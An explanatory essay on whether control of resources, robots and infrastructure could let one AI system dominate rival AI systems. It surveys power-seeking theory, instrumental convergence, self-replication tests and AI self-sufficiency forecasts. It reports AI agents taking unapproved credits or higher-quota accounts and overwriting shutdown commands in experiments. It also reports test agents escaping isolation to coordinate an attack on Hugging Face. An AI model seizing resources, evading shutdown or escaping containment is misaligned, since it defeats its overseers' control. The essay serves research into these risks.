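# Can control of resources and physical capabilities let one AI system dominate all the others?

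## What does it mean for one AI system to dominate the others?

In writing on advanced artificial intelligence, one AI system dominates the others when none of them can stop it, remove it or catch up with it. Some writers expect a system to reach this position by controlling resources. More computing power, money and machinery would help it pursue whatever goal it has, make it harder to switch off, and let it acquire still more resources, until the other systems could operate only with its permission. Other writers expect competition to last because rivals copy the leader, overtake it or combine against it.

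Suppose that two AI systems, A and B, run equally good software and A has ten times B's hardware. A can run ten times as many copies at once, so in a week it can write more code, earn more money and test more ideas for improving itself. Whether A keeps this lead depends on how fast each system grows. If both add 10 per cent to their hardware every year, A will still have ten times as much as B after a century, though B will by then have more than a thousand times the hardware A has now. If A adds 20 per cent a year and B adds 10, the ratio reaches a hundred to one in about 26 years. If B is the one growing at 20 per cent, perhaps because it copies A's methods, it catches up with A in the same time. Nobody can work out from the hardware alone whether A could break into B's data centres, or whether the owners of A's chips could turn them off.

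### Terms

An AI system is a model and all its running copies, to the extent that they act on the same goals, regardless of who owns the hardware. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, pointed out that the copies of one AI could together far outperform the rest of humanity, yet the AI might still have no decisive advantage because different parties would control different copies. She calls this the usual outcome for a new technology. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that maps the routes to a single winner, instead assumes that agents with the same goals coordinate well enough to count as one agent. This assumption is convenient for modelling, but the essay offers no evidence for it.

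Resources are the computing power, energy, money, data, machines and human labour that a system can use to act. Physical capabilities are the ability to act on the material world through robots, factories, laboratories, vehicles or weapons. A system's options are the future outcomes it can still bring about. Its resilience is how likely it is to keep working after failures, attacks or attempts to shut it down.

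*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) uses a distinction from the philosophy of power between power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, and power-over, the ability to get someone else to do what they otherwise would not. Bales applies the distinction to AI systems and people, but it also fits rival AI systems. An AI system with ten times its rivals' hardware has a great deal of power-to. Dominance is power-over, so an argument that resources lead to dominance has to show how power-to leads to power-over.

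### Four degrees of dominance

People use the word "dominance" for at least four positions, and evidence for a weak one easily passes for evidence of a strong one.

The weakest form of dominance is a lead in capability, meaning that the system does better than its rivals at the tasks that matter. How much advantage this gives depends on the size of the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper about competition between states, puts AI capability on a numbered scale and argues that a state with very advanced AI might overwhelm a competitor that still has today's AI, but might have no such advantage over one only slightly behind. On such a scale, a system at level 30 would have a greater advantage over rivals at level 15 than over rivals at level 29.

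A system can also hold most of the market, or most of the world's computing power, without being the most capable. Similarly, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a country's advantage might come from spreading AI through its economy rather than from leading AI development. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives that name to an early economic lead that feedback widens until the follower cannot restore the balance.

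A decisive strategic advantage is much stronger. Grace gives Bostrom's definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A system with this advantage could defeat every rival and every government, whether or not it ever tries. How large the advantage must be depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since the winner may have to be safe from every present and future attack. Nuclear weapons make such an advantage very hard to gain. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear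 power's ability to threaten retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also requires that the holder be able to get its way by every lever of power indefinitely. The paper adds that it is far from clear that anyone could have an advantage that meets this definition.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency actually rules its domain. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the domain's main features, including taxes and territory. The concept is broad enough to include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton may contain any number of independent agents with their own goals.

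A system can hold a decisive strategic advantage without founding a singleton, if it never uses the advantage. Many AI systems of equal strength could also found a singleton by agreement, with no dominant member. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but his judgement covers all of these routes. He gave no separate figure for one AI system beating the rest.

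### The AI system or its owner

Saying that A "has" its hardware could mean either that A directs the chips towards its own goals or that a company owns the chips and directs A.

Most writing on AI and dominance is about the owners of AI systems. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to seize power with AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a "monopoly" strategy, in which a single government-led project gains sole control of advanced AI, but favors deterrence among several powers. The evidence from economics and history is also about firms, armies and states that use AI as a tool or have no AI at all.

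That evidence applies to an AI system acting on its own goals only under further assumptions. The system must pursue its goals over long periods and across many tasks. Its copies must act together, even on different owners' machines. It must also control the resources it runs on. If a company with ten times the hardware of B's owner rents A out by the hour to a thousand customers, A itself may control none of that hardware. And the system must be able to keep its resources when owners, courts or police try to take them back. Bales thinks AI takeover deserves careful analysis but guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will probably act to reduce the risk.

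An owner may also lose the advantage that an AI system provides. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that advanced AI systems will likely have their own goals, so a nation's plan to dominate by building one may be fundamentally flawed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that whoever controls a superintelligent system could overthrow the government that built it, for instance through a backdoor secretly added by an engineer.

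### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the case for a single dominant AI system runs as follows.

1. More resources serve almost any goal. A system that proves theorems and a system that sells shoes both get further with more chips, energy and money, so each has a reason to acquire them.
2. Resources make a system harder to stop. Copies in fifty data centres survive the loss of one, and money buys spare capacity and protection.
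3. A lead grows instead of fading. The leader turns resources into more resources faster than its rivals do. It may do so through an intelligence explosion, a process in which better AI speeds up AI research, so that progress feeds on itself. The lead must also outrun diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others through copying, trade, hiring, publication or theft.
4. A large lead lets the leader remove its rivals or outgrow them. It can attack or threaten them, or it can expand until what they do no longer matters.
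5. Nobody combines in time to prevent it. Rival systems, their owners and governments either fail to see the danger or fail to act on it together.

The conclusion needs every step to hold, so it is more fragile than it sounds when told as a story. A reader who gives each of the five steps an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 33 per cent. *How far can AI jump* distinguishes two ways for a machine to become more powerful than everyone else, one big jump in progress or slightly faster growth over a longer time. A big enough jump would be a shortcut, producing the lead at once and leaving rivals little time to combine, so doubts about slow compounding do not apply to it.

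Strong agents today mostly trade with weak ones instead of removing them, so the claim that an AI system would remove its rivals needs a separate argument. *Paths to singleton* gives two reasons why trade is more common: conquest is expensive, and a weaker party's most valuable asset is often its people, whose value conquest largely destroys. These reasons may not apply between AI systems. If one AI system captured another's data centre, it could copy itself onto the machines and might use them as well as the previous system did. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a similar scenario between states, in which the first country to build superintelligence uses threats or military force to permanently stop every other AI programme.

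### Where the argument comes from

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied the argument about resources. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in 2008, describes "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The transcript of his ten-minute conference presentation, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot would resist being switched off because it could then play no more chess. It would also try to break into other machines, copy itself and take resources, because more space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal, and its chess goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts. A later posting on Omohundro's website, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that a system has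 reason to acquire resources early, since it can then use them for longer and keep rivals from using them. Still, if every system takes what it can, the result might as easily be a long stalemate as dominance by one system.

According to Grace's summary, the fifth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) asks whether a single AI project will get to dictate the future, and says the answer depends on how far that project is ahead of the next. Leading projects in the past have been a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. Whether a lead of that size is enough depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If progress accelerates steeply, a project that starts slightly late may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

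Bostrom also argued that an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely than a group of people to use it to form a singleton. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, repeats his list of what holds people back: limited appetites, decision rules that stop short of maximising, confusion and uncertainty, and trouble coordinating. For example, one reader of Grace's notes suggested that a United States government with an even chance of global hegemony or destruction would probably refuse the gamble, while an AI with no aversion to risk might take it. Wu accepts that these inhibitions would restrain an AI less, but objects that a system balancing several goals may not find world control the best choice. Whether an AI would form a singleton therefore depends largely on what sort of goals it has, which Bostrom's comparison with people does not settle.

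### The expectation of lasting competition

A unipolar outcome is a future shaped by one dominant AI system. The main alternative is a multipolar outcome, which Wu describes as a state in which AI systems with different goals each hold part of the power over the world and none can destroy or control the others. This state has to be stable for a significant time, but not forever. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that several American companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. A leading system would therefore have competitors at first.

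Wu's best point is that a rival needs only enough technology to hold the leader off, which Wu expects to take less time to build than enough to subdue everybody. Wu's argument about electricity is much weaker. Wu estimates that the 2016 version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, drew more than 164,000 watts, against about 20 for a human player, and argues that such physical limits would slow the leader while others caught up. But a shortage of power would slow the followers too, and the system with ten times the hardware presumably has the better supply.

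In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world. Unless a discovery is big enough to offset the difference in size, a small group that keeps it to itself will still do later research more slowly than everyone else combined, and larger groups will overtake it. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he called conceivable but unlikely. (By the same arithmetic, a developer with a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold increase.) Christiano did agree with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Grace found that people who reject the idea of a single winner often do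 so because they doubt that one project could become more capable than the rest of the world in less than a month.

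## Why would an AI system seek more options and resources?

The first step of the argument is that more resources help with almost any goal. This is part of a broader claim, called instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same sub-goals. Bostrom's list of these sub-goals includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. He pairs the claim with the orthogonality thesis, that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. If both claims are right, nobody can tell in advance what final goal an unknown AI system will have, but people can still guess some of its sub-goals.

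Omohundro and Bostrom argued this informally, and critics could answer that they were projecting human ambition onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) supported the argument with a theorem.

### The power theorem

The theorem concerns a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes choices over time. The model includes the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take, and the probability of each next state after an action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, and a rate near 1 describes a patient agent. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as the environment allows. Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask which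 actions are optimal for most goals.

They define the power of a state as the average value an agent could achieve from there, taken over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the greatest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and γ is the discount rate. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and cannot change it. The factor in front converts a total over an endless future into an average per step.

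Suppose a system must choose between two branches. The left branch leads to a single end state, where the system stays forever. The right branch leads to a junction from which it can choose any of three end states and stay there. Each of the four end states has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the system is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one is on the right with probability 3/4. The highest of three such rewards averages 3/4 and a single reward averages 1/2, so the junction has a power of 3/4 and the left end state has a power of 1/2.

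This result does not depend much on the uniform distribution. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the end states in 24 orders. The largest number lands on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They shuffle which state gets which reward in a reward function, then count how many of the shuffled versions favour each choice.

Their main theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. It has two conditions. Swapping the names of states in pairs must turn one set of long-run outcomes into part of a larger set, and the states in these two sets must play no part in the agent's other worthwhile outcomes. The theorem then shows that at least as many shuffled goals favour the larger set as the smaller one. A related result covers agents that give less weight to later rewards, but it needs symmetries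 that Turner and colleagues describe as hard to satisfy.

The result about survival follows easily. Shutdown is an end state with no way out, so an agent that can still reach many other end states will avoid it under most goals. The paper's illustration is the video game Pac-Man, with its rules intact but its scoring replaced by arbitrary rewards. Under most such rewards the player does better by dodging the ghosts, because thousands of outcomes remain open to a living player and only one to a dead one. (Whether having more resources actually makes a system harder to stop is a separate question.)

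### A rival at the fork

If a rival closes two of the three right-hand end states before the system chooses, one end state remains on each side. The probability that the right is better drops from 3/4 to 1/2, and the average value there also drops to 1/2. The system no longer has its earlier reason for going right, even though its goals haven't changed.

A Markov decision process has only one decision-maker, so other agents can appear in it only as part of the environment. They can react to what the system does, as the ghosts in Pac-Man do, but only by a fixed rule. The theorem is therefore about incentives in a setting without competitors that plan for themselves, and it does not show that seeking resources succeeds. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they write that they do not yet formally understand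 if, when or why power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

The rival also gives the system a new motive, which is to stop the rival from closing off end states. Averaged over goals, the best available end state is worth 4/5 when all four are open and 2/3 when only two are, so keeping the rival from closing any would be worth about 0.13 to the system. The reason a system has to keep its options open is therefore also a reason to interfere with whoever might close them, if it can do so with little effort. Whether having more resources would let it win that kind of conflict is a separate question.

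### From useful to worth pursuing

Resources can be useful without being rational to pursue, as the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues against Bostrom in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail. In the fork, the incentive to go right is also sensitive to any penalty for doing so. If entering the right-hand branch subtracts a quarter of a point, the probability that it is better falls from 3/4 to almost exactly 1/2, even with all three end states open.

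Some people reply that a superintelligent system could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is assuming something about the desires of an agent whose desires are supposed to be unknown. This seems right about costs such as effort or guilt, but less convincing about time and energy. Both are useful for nearly any goal, and a more capable system would presumably use less of them to acquire resources.

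Gallow draws an agent's desires at random and works out what it would rationally choose. In a one-off choice between two acts, each act has an even chance, whatever the acts are, so there is no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. He does find biases towards preserving one's desires, towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The fork is an example of the last of these, although Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards power in any ordinary sense. The bias against chance may even make an AI system less likely to attack another, since attacks usually have uncertain outcomes. The value of an uncertain act averages over good and bad results, so when several acts are available, a randomly chosen agent is less likely to prefer it to all the others.

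An agent that seeks power may still limit how far it goes to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs more than agents that pursue some power. It needs agents that pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim. Similarly, an AI system could want more chips without wanting to dominate every other AI system. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare this to states, which seek power but need not obliterate all their competitors, since they may value the people living in those states.

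Thorstad also doubts that developers will produce systems with goals extreme enough to go that far. He asked GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, to suppose it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question does not show what it would do with tools, a deadline and a real obstacle.

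### When power is predictable

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim against Gallow and Thorstad. He compares situations by the lotteries they offer, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the situation that offers the larger set, and will even take a small risk to reach it. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's lotteries in this way, but admits that this involves quite a bit of idealisation.

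Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so which option gives more power can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3. Another lets it raise any one outcome to probability 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 gets an expected value of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can avoid this problem without further knowledge of the agent's goals.

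Instrumental convergence is a better guide to what agents will do when the power they could gain is closer to absolute. The ability to bring about any outcome with near-certainty would serve almost any goal, so most agents would be tempted to seek it unless the risks were high or their prospects were already good. In a complex multipolar world, where even the strongest agents cannot hope for anything like absolute power and pursuing it is risky, instrumental convergence may be relatively little help in predicting what they will do. The motive to seek power is therefore easiest to predict for a system that already has a good chance of winning, and anyone arguing that one AI system could dominate the others must still show that some system will be in that position.

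Tarsney adds that power need not be zero-sum. If several friends order a pizza together and each would defer to any of the others, any of them can get whatever toppings they like. But when agents want different things and will not defer, one can get its way only if the others cannot prevent it. Rival AI systems competing for the same electricity would be closer to this second case, though two systems with compatible goals might not be.

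### Trained models

Turner and colleagues were cautious about applying their theorem to real systems. It holds only for optimal policies in finite environments, and they noted that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex settings. It also counts every shuffled goal equally, although developers try to specify good goals rather than pick them at random. Turner and colleagues still expected their main conclusions to generalise, and they suspected that goals which avoid harmful power-seeking might be hard to specify.

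A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement that the system be optimal. It covers a wide range of decision procedures that someone could redirect from one outcome to another by changing a parameter, including any procedure whose choices depend on expected utility. This answers the objection that no real system is optimal. The result is about most possible goals and doesn't establish which ones training produces, so a developer who reliably produced modest goals would have little to fear from it.

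### A reason to hold back

An AI system might want more resources and still decline to build what it needs to seize them. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) shows this in a "jungle" economy, a model in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has and the weak cannot form coalitions. Gans adds a single AI that wants to make paperclips. If it is stronger than every human and always has a use for more material, it takes everything. If it has to use resources to gain strength, it still becomes the strongest agent whenever each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses up, provided that it can take its first resources without using any up.

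Gans then makes two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and only an AI that specialises in gaining strength can gain it at full speed. This puts the paperclip AI in the same position as its human makers. The AI it would have to create would seek power for its own sake, become stronger than its creator, and take its creator's resources along with everyone else's. No paperclips would result, so the paperclip AI never switches it on. It does create AIs that specialise in research, since those cannot seize anything, and it trades for whatever else it needs.

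If the paperclip AI built another AI whose goal was to hand over the resources it took, Gans thinks the new AI could never be sure its job was finished, so it would keep accumulating power instead of shutting itself down. He accepts that his result fails if a system can improve itself and keep its original goal, which looks like a large exception. A system that rents more chips or starts a thousand more copies of itself becomes more capable without creating an agent with a different goal, at least as long as the copies keep the original one. Gans also models an economy with only one AI. If there were several, a system that held back could lose to one that took the risk.

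### Selection

Competition can also lead AI systems to seek resources, even if none of them reasons about sub-goals. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition spreads the AIs that gain influence, whether or not anyone designed them to. Selection requires only that AIs vary, that new versions inherit some traits from earlier ones, and that some versions spread more widely than others. Suppose 1 per cent of AI agents habitually claim more computing power than they need. They finish more work as a result, so their numbers grow 10 per cent faster each month than those of other agents. After four years they would make up about half of the total, even if neither they nor anyone else wanted this.

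The selection argument is a good reason not to rely on designers' intentions alone. But which agents spread depends on what buyers and developers reward. If companies drop agents that overspend, thrifty ones will spread instead. An agent may also spread because it is obedient, in which case its success increases its owner's influence rather than its own. And because many competing systems can share a trait that selection favours, the process could produce many AI systems that grab resources without any one of them dominating the others.

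### Experiments with language-model agents

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether AI agents would break rules when that helped them finish a job. Ten language models were given seven tasks in simulated workplace computer systems with tools, logs and written policies. Each task had an official route and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it had to submit a computing job before a deadline, and could use an account with a higher quota instead of its assigned account. Other tasks offered ways to tamper with shutdown or maintenance controls.

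Every task came in eight versions, which differed in factors such as monitoring, stakes, permission and whether the official route worked. Each model ran every version three times, for 168 runs per model and 1,680 in total. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

| Change to the task | Effect on how often agents took the shortcut |
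|---|---|
| Official route blocked | up 15.7 percentage points (from 4 to 37 of 210 runs) |
| Shortcut permitted | up 6.2 points |
| Policy made vague | up 4.8 points |
| Stakes made critical | no change |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | down 7.6 points, compared with a useful one |

The last row is the best evidence here for an instrumental motive, because the shortcut was allowed in both versions and only its usefulness differed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not claim to have confirmed instrumental convergence, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. In most of the cases they could verify, the agent tried the official route before turning to the shortcut.

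In the budget task, the official measures left a shortfall of 500 credits. One model, GLM-5.1, transferred that amount from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, uses "power-seeking" only for actions aimed mainly at more control, influence or surplus resources than an agent needs to survive in the short term. By a similar standard, GLM-5.1 broke a rule but did not seek power, because it took only enough to cover the shortfall. An AI system on its way to dominance would have to keep taking resources after the task was done.

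Other tests are harder to interpret. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, notes that experimenters often use a model's refusal to shut down as a stand-in for power-seeking. In one such experiment, models working through maths problems sometimes overwrote a shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a later analysis traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions. They also describe a study by Mia Hopman and colleagues (March 2026) that looked for scheming, including scheming to acquire resources, in realistic scenarios. Scheming was rare, but its frequency depended heavily on short additions to the prompt encouraging the model to act as an independent agent. An owner could add such text to make an agent more useful, so low rates under neutral prompts may not carry over to deployed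 systems. The tasks in *Instrumental Choices* were also short and involved no other agents, so they could not show whether a model would stockpile resources if it had months to work and faced rivals.

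## Does a larger system become harder to stop, and does it stay one system?

The second step of the argument is that resources make an AI system harder to stop. Most of the reasons apply to any organisation that wants to survive an accident. Extra copies and spare hardware let a system carry on after a loss, and money pays for parts, electricity and technicians. Its own power plant would keep it running through a blackout. If hospitals and banks come to depend on it, the people who could switch it off have a reason not to.

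These protections have limits. Money helps only while somebody will accept it, and a bank can freeze an account. If a system's copies run in ten data centres that all belong to one company, that company can shut them all down. Dependence protects the service more than the system that provides it, because a hospital can switch to a rival system that does the work equally well.

### Infrastructure and robots

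In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) discusses what would help an AI system gain and keep power against people's wishes. He is mainly concerned with people losing power, but he thinks the same factors matter in roughly the same way when one AI system tries to beat the others.

Carlsmith expects an AI system to find automated infrastructure much easier to control than infrastructure that needs human labour. A system that wants electricity from a crewed power station has to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten the crew, whereas at an automated station it only has to control the software and machines. Carlsmith thinks general-purpose robots and fast, flexible automated manufacturing are especially important, because they would give a system many more options for what to build and do. Unlike a machine that only welds car doors, a robot that can use ordinary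 tools could replace a failed cooling pump, lay a new cable and then help to build another robot. A system with enough of these robots would depend much less on money and on people's goodwill.

Carlsmith also stresses that getting and keeping power is much harder than seeking it, and that success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on the system's own abilities. The opposition may include other AI systems, some of them working for people. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and some research needs laboratories, workers and physical experiments. These are also hard to hide. A copy on one rented server might go unnoticed, but a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town will not. A system therefore becomes easier to detect as it grows, even though it gains spare capacity. Detection would matter less if people tolerated or supported the system, which Carlsmith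 considers possible.

He says a laboratory can shut down its AI system if it notices that the system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet. But if a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, people might be unable to destroy every copy without something as extreme as shutting down the internet. A system that is almost impossible to eradicate could still control far too little to dominate anyone.

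### Redundancy and shared failure

Suppose each of a system's sites has a 0.2 probability of failing in a given year, and the sites fail independently. The probability that all n sites fail that year is 0.2ⁿ, which is about one in ten million for ten sites.

If there is also a 1 per cent chance of a single event that disables every site, the probability that all n sites fail is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2ⁿ.

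| Sites | Total failure, independent causes only | Total failure, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 1.00% |

After the fifth site, adding more sites hardly reduces the risk of total failure. The system can reduce that risk much further only by making it less likely that a cause that would make all the sites fail together occurs.

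Some shared causes of failure are easier to deal with than others. Sites on one power grid lose power together, but the system can buy generators or a connection to a second grid. If all the sites depend on one chip supplier, losing it would not stop the machines already running, but no site could replace them when they wore out. Money solves this only if another supplier exists or the system can build one. A flaw shared by every copy is the hardest to deal with. If all the copies run the same model, a fault or weakness that stops one can stop them all. Running different models at different sites would reduce this risk, but those models may not pursue the same goals, so the system may not stay united.

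Many agents did stop at once in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on computer-security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the communicating agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process probably killed them, since none of the agents had discussed a point at which many of them would run out of budget together. Having hundreds of agents did not protect the group from whatever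 caused the stop.

The table counts only the loss of every site, which is a low standard for a system meant to dominate others. A system that keeps one site out of ten has survived but has lost nine tenths of its hardware. With independent failures at the same rate, a system with ten sites would lose three or more of them in about one year in three. Size does help here, because a system with a hundred sites would lose thirty or more in only about one year in a hundred, so its capacity would be much steadier than a smaller rival's. This benefit also depends on the failures being independent.

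### Copies without an owner's help

The owners of an AI system normally decide how many copies run and where. Copies would protect a system from its owners only if it could make them and keep them running by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a set of tasks called RepliBench that tests some of the skills this would take.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 tasks that cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copy there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The models did best on simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies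 and maintain access to the machines.

UK AISI tests the skills separately in closed-off environments and, where possible, simulates outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers. In the real world, a system would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone detecting it, so these results do not mean that a model could replicate itself in six attempts out of ten. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages and could not retry, it would get through all four 13 per cent of the time. UK AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

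The tests are better at ruling out self-replication than at proving it. UK AISI reasons that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, while one that can do them all might still fail to combine them. Rising scores therefore make self-replication harder to rule out, but they don't show that any system can escape. The best scores are more than a year old, and current models may well do better.

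A successful copy would still need someone's hardware. A copy on a rented server lasts until the money runs out or the provider closes the account. Making copies protects a system against losing any one machine, but not against a general shortage of machines, electricity or repairs.

### Surviving without people

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators of the Hugging Face attack, proposed a milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that she calls a completely self-sufficient AI population. Such a population would include the chips, power stations, factories and robots the AIs need, and the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

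At first the AIs would only have to keep running, which would require robots to maintain the power supply and data centers and repair whatever broke. More efficient software would let the AIs run some extra copies, but Cotra expects these gains to run out eventually. To grow further, the AIs would need new hardware. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers, turn the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centers and power sources. Over longer periods the AIs would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

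The milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. A system might be clever enough to run a power station but lack the robots to do it, because human crews had always done the work. Cotra expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their own operations as soon as they can, with the necessary abilities in widespread use across the industry no more than a couple of years after AI gains them. She thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

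The journalist Timothy B. Lee is far more doubtful. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he gives the milestone less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years and puts his median at 50 years. He also thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful but disagree about why. Cotra says manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of them, and she suspects that the robots' "brains" are a bigger problem than their bodies. If so, better AI could quickly make robots with existing designs useful. Lee thinks the bodies are far behind as well. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the force needed to pick up a fragile object. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a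 few days.

The number of robots matters too. Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on the work of tens of millions of people. If factories made 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would be making about 20 million a year eleven years from now. Even if each robot lasted only a year, about 20 million would then be working, near the bottom of Cotra's range. The number of robots her forecast requires is therefore not absurd, but the doubling would have to start soon, with robots good enough to replace people and durable enough not to spend most of their time in repair. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to the hundred million or more cheap, reliable robots he thinks would be necessary.

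Lee's best evidence is that machines can spread slowly even after they work. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch on pavements, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he believes the hardware needed no major breakthrough. This is a good reason to be cautious about forecasts based on demonstrations, but it is weaker evidence about chip factories, where the financial reward for automation could be much greater. Lee replies that routine work in these factories is probably automated already and that the remaining people may be there for their expertise.

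Workers have never written down much of that expertise. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Cotra answers that developers will have trained AI systems on this work because it is profitable, or that the systems will be able to use textbooks and experiments to work out what they are missing. Both answers rely on abilities that AI systems would still have to acquire. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that Cotra calls the bottleneck for making AI chips, is therefore a likely source of shared failure. Losing it would hurt the many rival AI systems that depend on it, but a system that secured its own supply would have an advantage over the rest.

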